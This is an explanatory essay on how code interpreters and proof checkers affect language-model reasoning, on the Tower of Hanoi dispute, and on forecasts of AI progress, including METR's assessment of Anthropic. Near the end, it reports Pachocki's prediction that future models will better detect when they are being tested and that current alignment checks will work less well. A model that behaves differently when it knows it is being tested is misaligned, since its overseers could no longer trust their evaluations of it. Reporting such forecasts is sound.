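A code interpreter lets a model carry out a long, exact procedure by writing a short program. A larger model usually makes fewer mistakes at each step, but without a tool it still has to write out the steps. In experiments by Laber and colleagues, models with up to 70 billion parameters needed about as many tokens as one with 1.5 billion.

### One problem in prose and in code

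How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 have digits that add up to 10? A model working in prose can go through them one at a time, writing lines such as "386: 3 + 8 + 6 = 17, no". At about 15 tokens a line, this takes 15,000 tokens, and one slip can spoil the count. With an interpreter, the model can write a single line of Python, about 25 tokens long:

```
sum(sum(map(int, str(n))) == 10 for n in range(1, 1001))
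```

The interpreter returns 63. Raising the limit to a million would make the prose version more than a thousand times longer, but the program would stay almost the same length and return 2,997.

A mathematician would instead use a shortcut. Three non-negative whole numbers can add up to 10 in 66 ways. Three of those ways use the number 10, which isn't a digit, so 63 remain. This argument fits in 100 tokens, so the program saves a lot of tokens only if the model doesn't find the shortcut.

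Solutions to competition problems often mix prose and code. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the largest real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number with |z| = 4. Their 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the real part in prose as 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, where θ is the angle of z, and used Python only to calculate √(324² + 432²) = 540. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size found 540 in prose, then rechecked its arithmetic and solved the problem again by another method.

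Across three sets of competition problems, the model with Python averaged 34.4% accuracy with 1,726 tokens, while DeepSeek's averaged 44.7% with 13,831, about eight times as many. Some of the token saving probably doesn't come from using code, because Bai and colleagues started from a base model that had never learned to write long chains of thought.

### From prompting to training

Researchers first got models to use code by prompting them. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to two groups that had models answer questions by writing a program and used an interpreter to do the calculation. In 2023, Schick and colleagues presented Toolformer, a system in which the model itself determines when and how to call a tool.

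Models now learn the same choice through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a correct final answer. An attempt contains prose, code and the interpreter's output. Developers exclude that output from the parameter update because the model didn't write it and learning to imitate it can destabilise training. The model trained by Bai and colleagues wrote code in more than 85% of its answers early in training and in nearly all of them by the end.

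Models that learned to reason in prose use tools inefficiently at first. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that DeepSeek-R1 often did a calculation in prose before writing code for it, then checked Python's result in prose. For 30 problems, they inserted hints into the model's reasoning at those points, such as a reminder that Python's arithmetic needs no checking. After training on these 30 examples, a 32-billion-parameter model used about 30% fewer tokens with similar accuracy.

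### The argument that tools extend a model's reach

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) offers a proof that tools let a model produce solutions it otherwise could not. The proof starts from the model's support, the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above zero. An earlier theorem holds that RL with checkable rewards can't enlarge this set, because the model never samples a solution with zero probability, so RL can't reinforce it.

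Ordinary language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu count a response only if its probability is at least a threshold ε.

They then compare two copies of one model, of which only one has a tool. The copy with the tool can write anything the other can, simply by not calling it. Now suppose that a solution requires the output of a function H, which assigns a random string of m bits to each new input and always returns the same string for the same input. The copy with the tool can look the string up. The other copy has to guess it, so

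q = p × 2^(−m)

where p is the probability of the solution with the tool and q its probability without. If m is 256, q is smaller than p by a factor of about 10^77. Any threshold between q and p puts the solution within reach of one copy and out of reach of the other.

The proof depends on the premise that a model without the tool can only guess. Lin and Xu define H so that this is true, and it is also true of something like today's share prices. It is false for most uses of Python, because a model can work out 1250 − 386 without it. The proof therefore establishes that some tools extend what a model can do on some problems, but not that a calculator does. It also does not account for the solutions a model may lose. A model that learns to make frequent tool calls must give less probability to solutions written only in prose, and some of those may fall below ε.

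Their second argument, about token efficiency, applies better to calculation. They set a budget of B tokens, including the prompt and the tool's output, and consider which strategies fit within it. In their experiments, responses were limited to 16,384 tokens. A model checking digit sums in prose at 15 tokens per number would reach that limit after about 1,090 numbers, while the one-line program would fit within it however large the range.

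This argument depends on both copies following the same strategy. A model that finds the counting shortcut solves the digit problem well within the budget, without a tool. Token efficiency matters for problems that have no short solution, or none that the model can find. A larger model may find more shortcuts, but it still has to write out a million checks if the problem requires them.

### What the experiments measured

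Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on two years of the AIME and on Omni-MATH-512, which takes from a larger collection the 512 hardest olympiad-level problems whose answers a program could check reliably. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

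| Benchmark | Pass@1, text only | Pass@1, with Python | Pass@256, text only | Pass@256, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH-512, eight attempts with Python performed about as well as 256 without it. Python made 15.4% of the problems newly solvable, while 1.8% were no longer solvable. The AIME has become too easy to show much of this benefit in commercial models. Li and colleagues list o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 99.5% on the 2025 contest with tools.

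The comparison is flawed because the model with Python had extra RL and the text-only model in the table did not. The extra RL could explain part of the gain in pass@1. It is less likely to explain the gain in pass@256, which fell when Yue and colleagues applied RL to text-only models. The 16,384-token limit also favours the model with Python, since long reasoning in prose is more likely to reach it.

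Bai and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing one base model with and without an interpreter, before any RL. Access to the interpreter clearly raised pass@k. With many attempts, the base model with the interpreter did better than the version they had trained with RL to use it. This suggests that the interpreter widens the range of problems a model can solve, and that RL then makes the model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but often narrows that range somewhat.

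In Lin and Xu's tests, Python helped even on problems that are not mostly calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each Omni-MATH problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. The model with Python had its largest lead over the same model without Python on the most algorithmic problems, but it still led by about 9 points in pass@256 on the least algorithmic ones.

One of their examples suggests how this can happen. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and fits inside a circle of radius a + b. The problem asks how many pairs (m, n) up to 100 allow such a polygon. The model first turned the geometry into an equation:

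m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and returned the correct answer, 940. Finding the equation took insight that Python couldn't provide, but the equation would have been little use if the model had needed to check 10,000 cases in prose.

Calling the tool earlier and more often did not by itself improve accuracy. When Lin and Xu rewarded early use of code, the model made its first call about 1,000 tokens into the answer instead of about 4,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed the same.

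### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a widely reported paper by researchers at Apple, argues that reasoning models have a basic weakness. Its best-known evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

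Shojaee and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to list every move needed to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles without tools. The models did well on small puzzles, began to fail at 7 or 8 disks and scored near zero with a few more. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

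The sharp drop is less informative than it looks, because a small, constant error rate per move would also produce one when each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model solves the 8-disk puzzle half the time and its errors are independent, it gets each move wrong about 0.27% of the time. At that rate it would solve 7 disks 71% of the time, 9 disks 25% and 10 disks 6%. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, since Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

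The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and was largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The comment raised three main objections.

One explanation was that the models ran out of tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens, so the 64,000 available are enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. This can't explain failures at 8 disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. The revised comment suggests instead that models abbreviate their answers, and quotes one that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves, so those models were also making mistakes.

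Lawsen's second objection was correct. In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They noted that the models mostly failed the river puzzle even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

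The third objection is the most relevant to tools. Lawsen asked models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000 tokens. The models used fewer than 5,000 and were nearly always right, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable percentage.

Apple's researchers barred tools on purpose. They compare the puzzles to an exam that makes students integrate by hand, because software would give the answer without showing whether the student understands. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so reproducing one proves little. They also doubt that a model that can't carry out steps reliably could write complex code. Lawsen's test counts against this doubt, at least for a familiar algorithm, because a model that failed at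 8 disks could write a correct program for 15. The model knew the method but needed an interpreter to carry it out accurately.

Two later experiments tested the output limit directly. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still struggled from about 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. But on river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder for it, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no Tower of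 Hanoi answer reached the 30,000-token limit, which also suggests that the output limit was not the main problem.

Newer models without tools have done better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on increasingly large Hanoi puzzles. The model solved 73% unaided and 91% with a method based on PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. Apple's results therefore reflect the models of early 2025 more than a permanent limit.

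Some researchers still see a limit on reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sudden drops in accuracy. They argue that a model that followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. But their formula for Hanoi raises the accuracy per move to the power 2^n − 1, the number of moves needed for n disks, which predicts a steep fall even for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 conference paper, places the limit for exact reasoning at roughly 19 to 31 steps and recommends handing longer tasks to tools. A fixed number of steps is hard to reconcile with Apple's data, where models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves but failed river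 puzzles that take 11.

### Can a tool make up for size?

Li and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models to use Python, and their results allow a rough comparison. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Parameters | Original model, no tools | After training with Python |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1% | 58.3% |
| 32 billion | 77.5% | 81.8% |

The larger model without tools scores 19 points higher than the smaller model with them. The tool may also account for less of the smaller model's score than it appears from the table, because that model's training included RL. Another team's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with RL but given no tools, averaged 56.3%. A small model with an interpreter can calculate as exactly as a large one, but it still has to understand the problem and write a correct program.

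Tools may matter more for models too small to reason well in prose. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025), models with up to 3 billion parameters repaired faulty code better when they used their tokens to interact with a tool instead of writing out their reasoning. With 8 billion parameters, writing out the reasoning worked better.

### Where tools help little

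An interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, even if the model has misunderstood the problem. Bai and colleagues examined 615 wrong answers to AIME problems and found that in 36% of them, all the code had run without an error. They believe these error-free runs mislead a model into stopping too soon. Their data don't show that the code caused the mistakes, but the explanation is plausible. Error messages can prompt a model to revise its work. Of the 345 correct answers, 39% included some code that had failed.

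How much code helps also depends on the type of problem. In the same study, code brought large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very little in geometry, even after RL. Bai and colleagues explain that geometry depends on setting up the right figure, and exact calculation doesn't help if the figure is wrong. Code can still help with geometry, as in one of Lin and Xu's examples, where the model placed a triangle on coordinates so that Python could calculate the lengths. The gain may be small partly because a 7-billion-parameter model rarely finds such a way to turn a figure into a calculation.

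In June 2026, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues studied what distinguishes models that use an interpreter well. They compared three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on symbolic puzzles, where accuracy ranged from 10.3% for Llama 3.1 to 66.5% for Qwen3. All three split problems into smaller goals. Qwen3 stood out because it checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its answers. It also abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44% of them, compared with 9% or less for the other two models.

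Results from three models can't establish that these habits cause success, so the team also trained models on examples with the habits added, then applied RL. Compared with the same training without the habits, adding them raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 44.7% to 49.5% for one Qwen2.5 model and from 51.6% to 52.8% for another. For Qwen3, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 65.6%. Qwen3 already had the habits, and the new examples made its answers much shorter, which may have disrupted reasoning that worked.

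Better reasoning can make tool use less reliable. *The Reasoning Trap* tested models with either no tools or only irrelevant ones. As RL improved the models' reasoning, they made up tool calls more often, even when the training covered only mathematics and involved no tools.

### Tools that check a proof

A proof checker such as Lean does a different job from a calculator. Its user writes a mathematical statement and a proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that every step follows from the rules. A very small example is

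```
example : 1250 - 386 = 864 := rfl
```

Lean accepts this line and would reject it if the last number were 865. In this role, Lean checks the 864 but doesn't supply it. For a serious theorem, the model or a mathematician still has to find the idea of the proof.

A proof checker like Lean makes repeated attempts far more useful, because it can find a single valid proof among hundreds of failures. Developers can also use its check as a reward in reinforcement learning, so that training with checkable rewards covers proofs as well as numerical answers.

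An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean, then AlphaProof found the proofs and Lean confirmed that every step was valid.

A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone translated the bottle problem into Lean and left out the 386 bottles already sold, Lean would accept a valid proof that the shop fills 52 crates. Mathematicians can compare a short formal statement of a famous conjecture with the original, which is much easier than checking the whole proof. Writing the correct statement may take most of the effort when the problem is an everyday one.

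## How do the levers compare, and what do forecasters expect of them?

A tool, a better prompt and a better set of training texts can be compared by how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of some improvement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

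compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

### A worked example

Li and colleagues' results for training with Python allow a rough calculation. The training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 10.2 points. Without tools, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 points more than the small one, so training with Python was worth 35% as much as a 21-fold increase in parameters. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size, the equivalent increase in parameters is

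21.3^0.35 = 2.9

If both models learned from the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to parameters, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 3. But much of that gain may come from RL, because the same-size model with RL but no tools scored only 2 points lower. That leaves a gain of about 1.2 for the interpreter.

The compute-equivalent gain also depends on how much scale helps with the task, so a large gain can mean either that an improvement works well or that scaling works badly. If the larger model had led by only 12 points, the same 10.2 points would have been equivalent to a 13-fold increase. On the Amharic proverbs, where size hardly helped Qwen 3, almost any successful fix would have an enormous compute-equivalent gain.

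### Estimates for each lever

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for five kinds of addition: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that calls a model repeatedly and organises its work), choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. Most raised benchmark scores more than five times the training compute would have, and some more than 20 times the compute would have. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

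These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to use chains of thought and tools. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the additions helped with different tasks. Developers also can't simply multiply the gains, because some additions, such as voting and longer thinking, may correct the same mistakes.

The table adds Patel and Han's estimates and some rough conversions of other published results.

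| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompting and similar additions | Mostly above 5, some above 20 | Various benchmarks, up to 2023 |
| Better training text, 2019 to 2025 | 12 | Small models trained with 10^19 FLOP |
| Better model design, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 | The same small models |
| Training with Python | About 3, including RL | Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters |
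| Access to the letters in each token | About 15 | Artificial spelling tasks |
| H-Net's learned groups of bytes | Just under 2 | General tests |

The last three rows convert differences in model size into training compute, and H-Net's figure also reflects its different kind of layer.

Input representation has no established compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues' five categories do not include tokenisation, and the experiments on number formats, byte models and grids reported accuracy or loss. An average would mean little because the effects vary so much. Turning a puzzle sideways could make GPT-4 fail almost every time, while longer tokens hardly changed GSM8K scores.

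Ivanov's November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, separates progress that comes with a better base model from progress that doesn't. It compares the ECI scores of open reasoning models at equal base-model perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web text and other pretraining data.

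So about half of the progress in open models came from something other than better text prediction, most likely RL and longer thinking. The other half includes gains from anything that improves text prediction, such as better data, so model size accounts for at most about half of the progress. Ivanov doubts that the split carries over to closed models. One reason it might not is that open developers can train on the output of stronger closed models, which could raise scores without improving the base model.

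### How fast do pretraining algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by what is left over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the standard assumption as

C = A × T

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Nobody observes A directly, so researchers work out how much capability should have risen from compute and credit algorithms with the rest. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way. The remainder can also include better data and anything else that the compute figures miss.

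*International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a widely used estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer would need an eighth of the original compute after two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar rate, a threefold improvement each year. It combines this with growth in training compute of four to five times a year to estimate that "effective compute" grows more than tenfold a year, or more than 30-fold when improvements after pretraining are included.

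These sums depend on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They estimate that two of the biggest advances saved a much larger proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the attention-based design of current language models. The other was the change from Kaplan and colleagues' way of dividing compute between parameters and text to Chinchilla's.

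In the second case, after two tenfold increases in compute, the older rule gives a model 30 times larger with only 3.2 times as much text, when both should have grown tenfold. The imbalance grows with each tenfold increase, so correcting it saves more compute in a larger run.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have made frontier developers tens of thousands of times more efficient. Algorithms have helped builders of small models about as much as better hardware has.

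An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion. It allowed the exponents in the scaling law to improve over time, which would make savings grow with scale, and found the effect negligible. The exponents changed by an estimated 0.001 to 0.01 or so per year, and a version of the formula with only this kind of progress predicted results about as well as one with no progress.

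That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because newer models have usually been larger. A formula fitted to past models therefore cannot easily separate algorithmic improvement over time from algorithmic improvement with scale. The newer evidence for scale dependence rests heavily on a few major changes, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as conclusive. A future advance could also work equally well at every model size.

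### When scale and algorithms share the credit

If an algorithm helps more at larger scale, its compute-equivalent gain is no longer a single number. Suppose an old and a new training recipe perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP. With the old one, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute^−0.10, and with the new one in proportion to compute^−0.12. The new recipe's gain at compute C is then

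(C / 10^18)^0.2

The gain from switching recipes is 2.5 at 10^20 FLOP, 16 at 10^24 and 40 at 10^26. A developer who switches at 10^20 and then scales up to 10^26 would attribute a gain of 2.5 to the recipe and most of the rest to scale. One who scales up first and then switches would attribute a gain of 40 to the recipe. Both end up with the same model, and neither attribution is more correct.

Ho and colleagues face the same choice in their benchmark-based estimates. Their main method assumes that better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every compute budget, but they warn that the gain might instead grow with the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to exploit them.

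Anthropic states that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms may have produced most of the recent gains, but those runs were still very large by historical standards, and the same methods might have improved a model trained with 10^22 FLOP much less. Gundlach and colleagues predict that limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, partly because researchers need large experiments to discover such methods.

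### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of what drives progress at a leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and had access to internal data on pretraining, RL, training compute and unreleased models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes findings that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The people quoted concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

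METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute may still have contributed to progress in both periods. If compute had quadrupled every year, it could have added the same number of points each year. That could explain much of the original pace, but not why the pace doubled.

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale RL sped up Anthropic's progress around then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals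 doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and at 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

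METR lists further reasons it could be wrong in either direction. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate broader progress, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates rose further just before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes understated practical effects. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

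Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a roadmap. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This applies especially to the 80% figure, the part most relevant to the dispute about scaling.

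### What the main figures predict

In OpenAI's post on its loss curve, Pachocki predicts that better text prediction will produce further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the pace that Cotra and Denain fitted to 2026, OpenAI would enter this range in two and a half months and reach the bottom in four. At the slower average pace since GPT-4o, it would enter the range in about seven months and reach the bottom in about eleven.

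A prediction of unspecified abilities is hard to disprove, since nearly every new model can do something new. Pachocki makes two predictions that are more specific. He expects models in this range to be more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and he expects current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He also thinks AI could conceivably produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

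Kaplan expects algorithms and RL to matter more than the size of any single run, though he agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to IT之家, McCandlish predicts that progress may speed up further as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much. Anyone could test this if companies disclosed their training compute. If the next leading Claude models need runs far above 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's position will look weaker.

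Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the present as a return to research, with much bigger computers. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn a skill from much less experience. He expects current methods to keep improving but to fall short of human-like learning, which he thinks is 5 to 20 years away. A model built before 2030 that learned an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person would contradict his forecast, especially if this ability came mainly from a larger version of today's training.

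LeCun also wants a different approach, in which systems learn to predict how the physical world changes instead of predicting the next token. He thinks text leaves out too much of what people learn from seeing and acting. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use current language models as the central component of an AI system.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. At the end of 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries, so Marcus could win even if models became much better at reasoning.

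### What researchers in general expect

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking).

The survey asked about a much more distant goal than better reasoning, so it doesn't show that most experts think scaling has stopped working, though people sometimes cite it that way. Someone could expect larger models to reason better every year and still give the majority answer. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, since it could include RL and tools as well as model size. The respondents answered before o3 came out, so their views may have changed.

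### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts that capability would level off have matched benchmark results poorly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon had recently been doubling about every three and a half months when *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, described a scenario in which progress slowed to the older seven-month pace by the end of the year. The rapid progress that Kinniment and colleagues found in November doesn't look like such a slowdown.

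Even forecasters who expected fast progress have underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR forecaster describes predictions made when the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the forecaster thought the predictions were much too conservative. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

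Models kept improving, as people who expected steady gains from size had predicted, but those people were largely wrong about the cause, since much of the improvement came from RL, longer thinking and better algorithms.

The sceptics have a better case on everyday work. In spring 2025, Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticised a popular extrapolation from METR's data, which predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people more than an hour. He objected to measuring difficulty by human working time, and pointed out that models still couldn't circle the r's in "strawberry". That example was poor, because the tokeniser may be to blame, but his doubt about messy tasks has held up better.

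In the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied, and more slowly than in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. RL also depends on such tasks, so it may have improved benchmark scores faster than it improved reasoning in ordinary work.
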